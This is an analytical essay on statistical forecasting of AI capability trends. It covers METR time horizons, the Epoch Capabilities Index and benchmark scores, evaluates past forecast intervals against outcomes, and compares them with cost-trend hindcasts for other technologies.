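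Persistent shocks are harder to rule out as an explanation for Epoch AI's bend. If errors are independent, adding a bend at a date fixed in advance removes about 7% of the sum of squared residuals from 17 points. In a long random walk, a bend at the midpoint removes about 37% on average, and a bend at the best-fitting date removes more. Epoch AI's bend removed 42%, reducing the sum from 237 to 138. A random walk with constant average growth could easily produce an improvement of that size.

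Time horizons show a similar change. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in METR's data, beginning in October 2024. METR's own first results were less clear. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, raised the possibility of an acceleration in 2024, but found that growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate since 2019 when the shortest tasks were left out.

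By January 2026, the choice of starting year for the trend made a large difference to the forecast. METR (2026) reported doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. If the time horizon grows at those rates from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, it reaches one-month tasks in summer 2028, September 2027 and February 2027 respectively. METR gives no interval for the 89-day estimate, which is based on the fewest systems.

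### Did reasoning systems cause the break?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, predicted the later points, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main measure was the prediction error over the next six months. A curve that only fits past noise should do badly on this test, although the series are short and the first fits used only four or five points.

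Three of the four metrics (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks) showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate lines, one for reasoning systems and one for the rest, described the data best overall. Reasoning systems started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also described the data well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

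The fourth metric, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives AI systems five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training hasn't focused on those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning systems, so a break would be hard to detect. The other three metrics focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier, so the acceleration may be weaker for other kinds of work.

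In its latest update, which uses scores from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that ECI scores rise by 14 points per year for reasoning systems and 6 for the others. The 13 record-setting reasoning systems, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, lie close to a straight line. Their residuals have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.03 and a Durbin-Watson statistic of 1.90. For a random walk of that length, the Durbin-Watson statistic would average a little over 1. Thirteen points are too few to rule out moderate correlation, but much of the correlation around a single ECI line seems to disappear once the fit allows for the break.

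The line for non-reasoning systems is less convincing because it also has a bend. The record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the following year. Excluding GPT-4 raises the growth rate for non-reasoning systems from 6.4 to 10.8 points per year, so reasoning systems improve 1.3 times as fast rather than 2.2 times. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, so the apparent size of the break depends heavily on one uncertain measurement. Progress among non-reasoning systems also helps explain why the best break date, April 2024, came five months before the first reasoning system.

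The update includes a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting system. The interval combines uncertainty in the scores with the scatter around the line. For 1 January 2027, the forecast is 170 points, with an interval from 166.2 to 176.4. Over a short forecast horizon, this interval is wide enough to cover a trend break. If growth had fallen back to 8.3 points per year in June 2026, the trend would have reached about 166.6 by January, just inside the interval. After two years at the slower rate, the trend would be almost 12 points below the forecast.

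### Several curves through the same points

A forecaster who has settled on a period still has to choose the shape of the curve. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes for the trend in AI ability to METR's newer data: a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law and an S-shaped curve that levels off. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in time horizons. Moss's statistical model estimates each AI system's ability and each task's difficulty together, and allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

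All four shapes fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting data left out of the fit differed by at most about six points, and their predicted success rates were almost equally accurate. The dates when they cross two thresholds are far apart:

| Shape | One-month tasks (95% interval) | 125-year tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
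| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

Each interval is a Bayesian credible interval that contains 95% of the probability if the chosen shape is right. For 125-year tasks, the straight line's interval is 28 months wide. A range covering all three rising shapes is 63 months wide, and it leaves out the possibility that progress levels off. Moss warns that even the separate intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats human completion times as known exactly.

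Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date barely moved from Moss's initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. In such a case, the width of the band comes from the forecaster's assumptions rather than the data.

Members of METR's team replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the shapes would probably fit the early years badly. Moss then added the older data, and the four scores were even closer together, within about three points. The longer series had a visible kink that a single smooth curve didn't fit well. Moss hadn't fitted a line with a bend, but a commenter later did, and the bend fell in early 2024. When the commenter combined the bent line with the straight one, the bent line received 64% of the weight, though the two fitted almost equally well.

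METR defends the exponential curve because it fitted systems released up to March 2025 much better than either a straight line in minutes or a hyperbolic curve. METR also considers an S-shaped logistic curve a poor choice, because growth in horizons shows no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

The algebra supports the second point. If L is the ceiling and h is the current horizon, then

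logistic curve = exponential curve × (1 − h/L)

The logistic curve is 10% (0.15 doublings) below the exponential at a tenth of the ceiling, and 0.42 doublings below it at a quarter. METR's error bars for a single system correspond to about 0.4 to 0.6 doublings, so the slowdown would be hard to see until the horizon was within about two doublings of the ceiling. Steady exponential growth so far is therefore consistent with a ceiling only three or four doublings above the latest system.

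In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) found a slowdown when they fitted a sigmoid, or logistic curve, to 15 of METR's systems. The curve's midpoint was in June 2025, after which growth would slow. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in minutes rather than on a log scale, so a ten-minute error counts the same for GPT-4, whose horizon is about five minutes, as for GPT-5, whose horizon is more than two hours. As a result, the last few systems largely determine the fit.

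A sigmoid levels off at twice its midpoint value. METR estimated horizons of 91 and 110 minutes for systems released shortly before and after June 2025, so a midpoint in that month implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last of the 15 systems, and its estimated horizon on the same tasks was 289 minutes, which is above that ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a version with separate sigmoids for base ability and reasoning. Its reasoning curve reaches its midpoint in June 2026, and the forecast stays close to METR's trend until July 2026 and then flattens. They say their work shows that exponential forecasts are fragile, but they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

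The curve could also bend because of the scale used to measure progress. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the roughly linear relationship between a task's difficulty and the logarithm of the time it takes a human may not hold for longer tasks. If tasks that take a human between a week and a month turned out to be about equally hard for AI systems, horizons could jump from a week to a month with little real improvement.

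### A forecast with a break built in

A forecaster who knows what drives a trend can put an expected break into the forecast. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this for computing power. They assume that a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. If both uses of compute grow at the same rate, then

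growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here ε is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute, and λ/β is the long-run percentage improvement in algorithms from 1% more experimental compute. Growth rates are on a log scale. If compute growth halves, horizon growth also halves.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant by comparing AI systems of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single value of ε accounted for 91% of the variation, or 95% after an adjustment for training efficiency. They then applied OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI systems can complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

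The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is about five times shorter, which puts it 2.3 doublings behind. Those extra doublings all have to happen after growth slows, so if the doubling time rose from 207 to 414 days, each one would add 207 days to the delay.

Some variations barely change the result. For example, if algorithmic progress also depends on the number of researchers, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Others lengthen the delay. There is some sign in the Llama and Qwen data that ε falls as compute grows, and allowing for this raises the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. The forecast leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up research enough to overcome a shortage of compute.

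The equation matches the older trend well. With the values of ε and λ/β that Whitfill and colleagues use (0.454 and 0.95), compute growth of 4.2-fold per year gives horizon growth of 3.6-fold, close to the observed 3.4-fold (a doubling every 207 days). The newer trend is harder to explain, because a doubling time of 131 days means 6.9-fold growth per year, which would require compute to grow about ninefold. Epoch AI found that training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold per year from 2017 to 2024, but attributes this to language models catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. Training compute for the largest language models grew only about fivefold per year after mid-2020. However, total research compute may have grown faster than training compute.

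The faster trend also brings the forecast forward. If the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every 131 days, starting from Claude Opus 4.5, they reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in September 2027, before the projected slowdown. They reach 80% reliability on those tasks around July 2028, which removes most of the seven-year delay. A compute slowdown could still delay later milestones, but the length of that delay depends on how far AI systems get before the slowdown begins, and therefore on whether the 2024 acceleration lasts.

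### Can a trend's age predict its end?

Scott Alexander proposes a rule for forecasters who don't trust any explanation of the trend. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), he argues that the median guess for how long a trend will continue should be how long it has lasted so far. He calls this Lindy's Law. If someone comes across a process at a random moment in its life, they are as likely to be in the first half as in the second. With the distribution that Alexander uses, a trend of age a lasts at least another t years with probability

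a / (a + t)

He dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance of the trend ending within two years is then 2/9, or 22%. The median time remaining is seven years, but the average is infinite because the distribution has such a long tail.

Alexander's rule estimates the chance of a trend break from the time since the trend last changed shape, so uncertainty about past breaks makes the chance of a future one uncertain too. If growth changed in 2024, the trend was between 2.2 and 2.7 years old in December 2026, and the chance of another change within two years is 43% to 48%, about twice his figure. A forecaster who doubts the 2024 break can keep Alexander's lower figure.

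The rule also assumes that people come across trends at random moments, but a trend attracts the most attention after an unusually steep run. OpenAI's compute trend was about six years old when OpenAI published it in 2018. The rule would have given a 14% chance of a break within a year, and Epoch AI dates the slowdown to around then. One case can't refute a probability of 14%, but it illustrates the selection problem.

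The rule also doesn't predict the direction or size of a change, and both are needed to set a band. If growth of 2.8 doublings per year rose or fell by a factor of 1.5 halfway through a three-year forecast, the outcome would be 2.1 doublings above the forecast or 1.4 below it. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023, extended over the same three years, is about ±1.7 doublings. A single break of ordinary size can therefore move the outcome about as far from the forecast as the edge of the published interval.

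## How have forecast intervals for AI compared with what happened?

AI systems progressed more over the following year than METR's interval for the growth of time horizons allowed. Intervals that people set by judgement for benchmark scores at the end of 2025 contained the actual scores about as often as they should have. But few AI forecasts have reached their target dates, and many of the misses share a cause.

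### METR's growth rate

In March 2025, METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that time horizons had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. This is a statistical interval for the past growth rate, so it serves as a forecast only if that rate stays the same. METR warned that real forecasts would have larger errors.

The newest system in that analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. The table lists later systems with longer horizons and how many doublings the fast end of METR's interval would have allowed by each release date.

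| AI system | Released | Time horizon (95% interval) | Doublings since Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Doublings at 171 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes (48 to 165) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes (68 to 281) | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes (110 to 1,268) | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | 3.6 | 2.0 |

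METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists the first three horizons, which are for the original tasks. All three systems were ahead of the fast end of the forecast interval, but measurement error in Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could explain the gap up to November 2025. Claude Opus 4.6's lead is harder to explain this way, because even the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is 2.4 doublings above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is also uncertain, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes on the revised tasks. If the two errors are independent, the low end of the 95% interval for growth is about 2.1 doublings, still slightly above the 2.0 at the fast end of the forecast.

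Claude Opus 4.5 gained 2.4 doublings over Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the revised tasks and 2.3 on the original ones, so the change of tasks isn't the explanation. The flat stretch that Fithian found in the difficulty scale isn't the explanation either, because it ends at about 30 minutes and all of this growth was above that.

METR's central date for one-month tasks, late 2029, is about five months later than an extrapolation from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would give, which implies that the system was also roughly 0.7 doublings above the trend line. The forecast missed by even more when measured from that line.

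METR had published two other estimates that did better. A fit to 2024 systems alone, in which METR had less confidence, gave a doubling time of 104 days, or 3.3 doublings over the period in the table. In the blog post announcing the paper, also called *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR wrote that it was fairly confident the trend was "around 1-4 doublings per year". This range was a judgement with no stated probability, and was about 4.5 times as wide as the statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.1. Growth up to Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.8 doublings per year, just inside the judgement range.

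More recent results show the same pattern. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that systems including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. The figures accompany METR's November 2026 update, which added longer tasks. Between February 2025 and that update, a doubling time of 212 days would have raised the time horizon from 59 minutes to about 8 hours, and a doubling time of 171 days would have raised it to about 13 hours, compared with the roughly 40 hours in a working week.

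METR's 80% interval for the arrival of one-month tasks, late 2028 to early 2031, cannot be checked yet. However, if a system had a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, only 2.1 doublings remain. Even at 249 days per doubling, the slow end of METR's interval for doubling time, one-month tasks would arrive in spring 2028. They will arrive within the forecast interval only if growth is much slower than that, or if the latest horizon estimates are too high.

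### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published predictions for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median for the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. This is a 60% interval based on judgement, so outcomes should fall outside intervals like this two times in five, once above and once below.

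The longest measured horizon was just under five hours when Cotra made her forecast for the end of the year. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours, and that she forecast 24 because growth might have sped up. On 5 March, after METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

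The next measurement using METR's tasks was too imprecise to test the forecast. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval extends beyond both ends of Cotra's, so the model's actual horizon could be below, inside or above her interval.

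To estimate the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks near that length, with both successes and failures. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least once. With so few hard tasks left, one or two unusual results can change the estimate a lot.

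The length of those tasks is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical variation between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would hardly affect the growth rate, but it would change an estimate of 24 hours to about 10 or 55, both outside Cotra's interval. Even a 20% reduction, the largest effect of the correction described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), would move an estimate of 45 hours, which is outside the interval, to 36 hours, which is inside it.

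Cotra had expected METR to need new tasks and accepted that they would change what her forecast measured. METR's November update included such tasks and put the time horizon at about one working week, almost exactly her 80th percentile. If that figure holds, her original median was 0.7 doublings too low, and her revised guess of over 100 hours was at least 1.3 doublings too high. The forecast doesn't resolve until 31 December, and the result may depend on which tasks METR counts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems did much worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

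Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 look less conservative. Her median for the ECI was 169 points, based on the growth rate since 2024 of 15.5 points per year. Epoch AI later forecast 170 for 1 January 2027. Cotra's time horizon forecast stayed closer to the slower long-run rate.

Cotra also chose five tasks that she thought AI systems had about an 80% chance of achieving by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, AI systems should achieve about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by then. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she judged in mid-August that they had achieved or probably achieved three of the easier tasks: playing a Pokémon game, making a simple visual novel and solving the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It was unclear whether they had achieved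 one of the harder tasks, writing a publishable mathematics paper. Cotra estimates that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than she expected, but the number of tasks achieved so far wouldn't by itself show that her probabilities were wrong.

### Benchmark scores at the end of 2025

Two groups forecast AI scores on the same three benchmarks for the same date, one with a statistical model and the other by judgement. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix real software bugs, Cybench uses tasks from cybersecurity competitions, and RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning research tasks, scored so that the human expert baseline is 1.

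In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made the statistical forecasts in two steps. They first fitted a straight line to the Elo ratings of leading AI systems by release date. These ratings come from a website where users choose the better of two systems' answers. The researchers then used an S-shaped curve to convert the ratings into benchmark scores. Where they had the data, they made separate forecasts for a simple software set-up around the AI system and for the best set-ups available.

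The other forecasts come from an AI Digest survey with 421 respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results. The table shows Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts that assume the best set-up, where they exist. Their RE-Bench forecast assumes little work on the set-up.

| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Median survey forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
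| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Both methods gave forecasts that were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, by similar amounts. The survey forecast was much closer on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because most of their data came from before reasoning systems. In their earlier tests on older benchmarks, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, but some of those tests looked only two months ahead. Over about a year, the errors on the two benchmarks scored in per cent were 6 and 16 points.

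The forecast's 95% intervals for when scores would reach certain levels came from 10,000 bootstrap samples. The interval for RE-Bench to reach the expert baseline ran from August 2025 to May 2033, with a central estimate of December 2026. Gemini 3 Pro set the record of 1.13 in late 2025, on five of the seven tasks, so the outcome was inside the interval and close to its early end. An interval almost eight years wide is likely to contain the outcome, but is of little use for planning the next two years.

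The interval for SWE-bench Verified to reach 90% ran from October 2025 to September 2027. The record was 80.9% at the end of 2025, so progress had not clearly been faster than the interval allowed. The interval for Cybench to reach 90% started in April 2026, and the record was already 82% at the end of 2025. Wide intervals are reasonable for individual benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues cite work by David Owen, who found that training compute could predict average performance across many tasks but not performance on individual ones.

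The survey provides the best evidence on coverage, because some respondents also gave 80% intervals:

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
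| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly the stated level. Across all seven questions, the share was 77%. Intervals for revenue, measured as December's revenue multiplied by twelve, were clearly too narrow. The typical respondent expected more public concern than there was. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, so the coverage figure for that benchmark may be based on the lower score.

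These 906 intervals were tested against only seven outcomes. If every respondent had given the same interval, each row would show either 0% or 100%. Respondents also chose whether to give an interval, and only about two in five did for the benchmark questions. The survey therefore shows that this group's intervals were about the right width for benchmarks in 2025, a year when the median forecasts were mostly close.

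The timing of the forecasts also mattered. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from about 2% to 24%. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Forecasters could take the jump into account at once, while a trend fitted to data that ended a few weeks earlier would have missed it.

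Some prominent forecasts for 2025 expected too much progress. Cotra, who came third in the survey, overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Aaron Staley pointed out in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) that *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, needed a SWE-bench score of 85% by the end of August 2025. The best score was 75%. The scenario forecast a single path, so this miss can't show whether forecast intervals are too narrow.

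### Earlier forecasts

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from the forecasting company Hypermind for results one year later. They covered MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, and two image and video benchmarks. The best MMLU score in 2022 was 68%, compared with a forecast of 57%, and the best MATH score was 50.3%. Both were far out in the upper tails of the forecast distributions. The other two results were also towards the tails, but the forecasters had given them a reasonable probability.

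A forecaster who commented on *AI forecasting one year in* said part of the problem was that Hypermind's website sometimes limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. They thought a wider limit would have had a 40% chance of bringing the MMLU result inside their own 90% interval, but that the MATH result would very probably still have been outside.

*AI forecasting two years in* reports that in the second year the MATH result was inside Hypermind's range, but the MMLU result was again far outside. Steinhardt's forecasts that year were much better, with the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. He made his forecasts a month before Hypermind's forecasters made theirs, and they could read his published predictions, so their miss wasn't due to a lack of information.

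Open Philanthropy reviewed a larger set of AI questions from a tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Widening every interval only toward faster progress would have improved the forecasts for benchmarks but worsened those for computing power.

Cotra's 2020 report on the arrival of human-level AI estimated how much computation such a system would need and when developers could afford it. Cotra expected effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with improvements in algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold per year, but gave no interval for this important input. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* compares the report's inputs with later data that John Crox collected from Epoch AI, in which effective compute grew 10.7-fold per year.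 Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

Most of the gap came from algorithms. Cotra assumed they would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, while the later estimate was 3 times. Her main source, a study of six image-recognition systems, implied a rate of about 1.7 times a year, but she lowered it because she thought progress on a narrow task might overstate progress towards human-level AI. She was fairly close on spending and the price of computation.

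Critics had identified the missing uncertainty before these data were available. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, argued that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it treated algorithmic progress and the rate at which computation got cheaper as fixed numbers. Her final forecast was a probability distribution centred on the 2050s, with less than 10% probability on dates as early as the current median. But its width came mostly from uncertainty about how much computation would be needed.

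The size of this miss is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range for yearly algorithmic progress, 1-fold to 50-fold, includes both Cotra's figure of 1.3 and Epoch AI's. Even if we drew an interval around Cotra's figure, we would have no exact outcome to compare it with.

### Counting hits and misses

The next table lists the forecasts that gave an interval or a full distribution. "Faster" means that progress or growth exceeded the central forecast.

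| Forecast | Type of interval | Interval | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of time horizons (METR, 2025) | Statistical, 95%, for the past rate | 1.5 to 2.1 doublings per year | 3.8 per year to February 2026 | Miss, faster |
| Growth of time horizons (METR, 2025) | Judgement, no stated level | 1 to 4 doublings per year | 3.8 per year to February 2026 | Hit, faster |
| Date of one-month tasks (METR, 2025) | Statistical, 80% | Late 2028 to early 2031 | Not yet due | Likely miss, faster |
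| Longest time horizon in 2026 (Cotra) | Judgement, 60% | 15 to 40 hours | About 40 hours in November | Too close to call |
| RE-Bench reaches expert baseline (Pimpale and colleagues) | Statistical, 95% | August 2025 to May 2033 | Late 2025 | Hit, faster |
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% (Pimpale and colleagues) | Statistical, 95% | October 2025 to September 2027 | 80.9% at the end of 2025 | No miss by then |
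| Cybench reaches 90% (Pimpale and colleagues) | Statistical, 95% | April 2026 to April 2029 | 82% at the end of 2025 | No miss by then |
| Five benchmarks in 2025 (AI Digest survey) | Judgement, 80% | One per respondent | Five scores | 81% hits, mixed directions |
| AI revenue in 2025 (AI Digest survey) | Judgement, 80% | One per respondent | $30.4 billion | 58% hits, faster |
| Public concern in 2025 (AI Digest survey) | Judgement, 80% | One per respondent | 0.625% | 73% hits, slower |
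| MATH and MMLU in 2022 (Hypermind) | Judgement | Full distributions | 50.3% and 68% | Two misses, faster |
| MATH and MMLU in 2023 (Hypermind) | Judgement | Full distributions | Inside for MATH, far outside for MMLU | One hit, one miss |
| MATH and MMLU in 2023 (Steinhardt) | Judgement | Full distributions | 41st and 66th percentiles | Two hits |

The time horizon results and the RE-Bench result all reflect the acceleration that began in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's revised estimates, puts recent growth at about tenfold per year, up from about threefold before 2024, and links the change to reinforcement learning. Anyone who extrapolated the older rate would have made the same error on every metric that reinforcement learning improved, so these results are closer to one failed assumption than to several separate failures.

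The 2022 misses on MATH and MMLU may also share a cause. According to another comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, the only MATH results available when Hypermind's forecasters made their predictions came from GPT-2 and GPT-3. Researchers had not yet reported results with two methods that later raised scores: having the model write out its reasoning step by step, and choosing the most common of several answers.

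The arithmetic resembles that for correlated residuals. If n forecasts have the same probability of missing, and every pair of misses has a correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent forecasts. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.8. Three independent 80% intervals would all miss only 0.8% of the time, but if one event can push all three outcomes outside their intervals together, the chance can be as high as 20%.

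The same dependence could soon make forecasts miss in the other direction. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on compute. Growth showed no sign of slowing by November 2026, when it was still tenfold per year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. If it does slow, all the forecasts that have switched to the faster rate will be too high at once.

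Misses also attract more attention than hits. Cotra reviewed her time horizon forecast ten months early because it already looked wrong, and she would have had less reason to write about it if it had been on course. The AI Digest survey avoids most of this bias because the organisers set the questions in advance and published every result. It also has the best coverage of any forecast set in the table.

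Counting misses before all the forecasts have come due adds another bias, because the count will include too many cases of faster-than-expected progress. A record can only rise, so a forecast of its level at the end of the year can prove too low in February but can't prove too high until the year ends. Similarly, if AI systems reach one-month tasks in 2027, it will be clear immediately that METR's interval was too late, but it would take until 2031 to be sure that the interval was too early.

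Even without these biases, there are too few outcomes to estimate coverage. If seven out of ten independent 80% intervals contained the outcome, the 95% confidence interval for their true coverage would run from 35% to 93%. It would take about 30 independent outcomes to have a good chance of telling 80% coverage from 60%.

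## What do forecasts for other technologies show?

Solar panels, transistors and industrial chemicals have cost records that go back decades, so researchers can test thousands of past forecasts against them. Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts from a random walk with drift, whose intervals are already much wider than the band around a trend fit. They still had to make the intervals about 1.3 to 1.4 times as wide to match the actual errors.

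### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. About three quarters of the 53 are chemicals and metals. The others include transistors, hard drives, wind turbines and DNA sequencing. The records run from 8 years for sorbitol, a sweetener, to 79 years for US milk.

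For each technology, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from every possible starting year, using only the data up to that year. They averaged the five most recent yearly changes in the logarithm of cost and extended that rate from the latest cost. This gave 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead. To compare steady technologies with volatile ones, they divided each forecast's error by the typical size of the yearly shocks, K, estimated from the same five changes.

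The 6,391 forecasts are not independent, because neighbouring forecasts share most of their data. Farmer and Lafond therefore simulated many copies of the data set, giving each simulated technology the same record length, average improvement and volatility as the real one. They ran the same hindcasts on every copy to see how much the average error could vary by chance. Long records also produce far more forecasts than short ones, and milk alone accounts for about a fifth of the total, but giving every technology equal weight didn't change the overall result.

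### Shocks that carry over

Farmer and Lafond tested a random walk in which part of each shock carries over into the following year:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change and vₜ is a new, independent shock. Suppose a shortage raises costs by 10% this year. If θ is 0, costs stay about 10% above their previous path. If θ is 0.63, the shortage raises them by roughly another 6% next year, and both increases last.

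With θ = 0, the model predicted squared errors about half as large as the actual ones. If errors are normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval based on those predictions contains only about 83% of outcomes. Setting θ to 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly all horizons. The table shows how much θ = 0.25 and θ = 0.63 widen an interval based on 33 yearly changes, compared with θ = 0. The value 0.25 is the average that Farmer and Lafond estimated directly from the cost records.

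| Years ahead | Widening with θ = 0.25 | Widening with θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 times | 1.00 times |
| 2 | 1.11 times | 1.20 times |
| 5 | 1.17 times | 1.31 times |
| 20 | 1.20 times | 1.36 times |

Some of the records contain clear trend breaks. Farmer and Lafond didn't model these separately, but the breaks contributed to the forecast errors and so to the value of θ that matched those errors. Even so, the errors grew with the forecast horizon at about the rate expected for a random walk, and there was little sign that extreme errors were unusually frequent.

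Forecasts also improved when Farmer and Lafond used more history, up to 16 yearly changes, which suggests that growth rates were fairly stable. AI time horizons have behaved differently so far. METR's trend fitted only to 2024 systems predicted the following year better than its trend fitted to all systems since 2019.

### One θ for every technology

Farmer and Lafond used a single θ because most records are too short to estimate it for each technology. For eight of the 53 technologies, the estimate was at or near 1 or −1, the limits of its range, which suggests the calculation failed. The other 45 estimates averaged 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.35, and 35 of them were positive. The 0.25 value comes from weighting these estimates by the number of forecasts.

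The forecast errors ruled out a θ of 0.25, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.011, but were consistent with 0.63. However, Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match those same errors. It is best understood as a correction for everything the simple random walk leaves out, including changes in the rate of progress as well as autocorrelation. They also think the true θ probably differs between technologies.

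The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 fits a more general pattern of forecasts doing worse than the fit to past data suggests. In *Sampling distributions of post-sample forecasting errors*, Makridakis and Winkler (1989) compared statistical models' errors on the data they were fitted to, called residuals, with their errors in later forecasts and found "quite large" differences. Farmer and Lafond cite this work as evidence that intervals based on residuals are too narrow. Even when residuals look random and normally distributed, forecast errors may not behave the same way.

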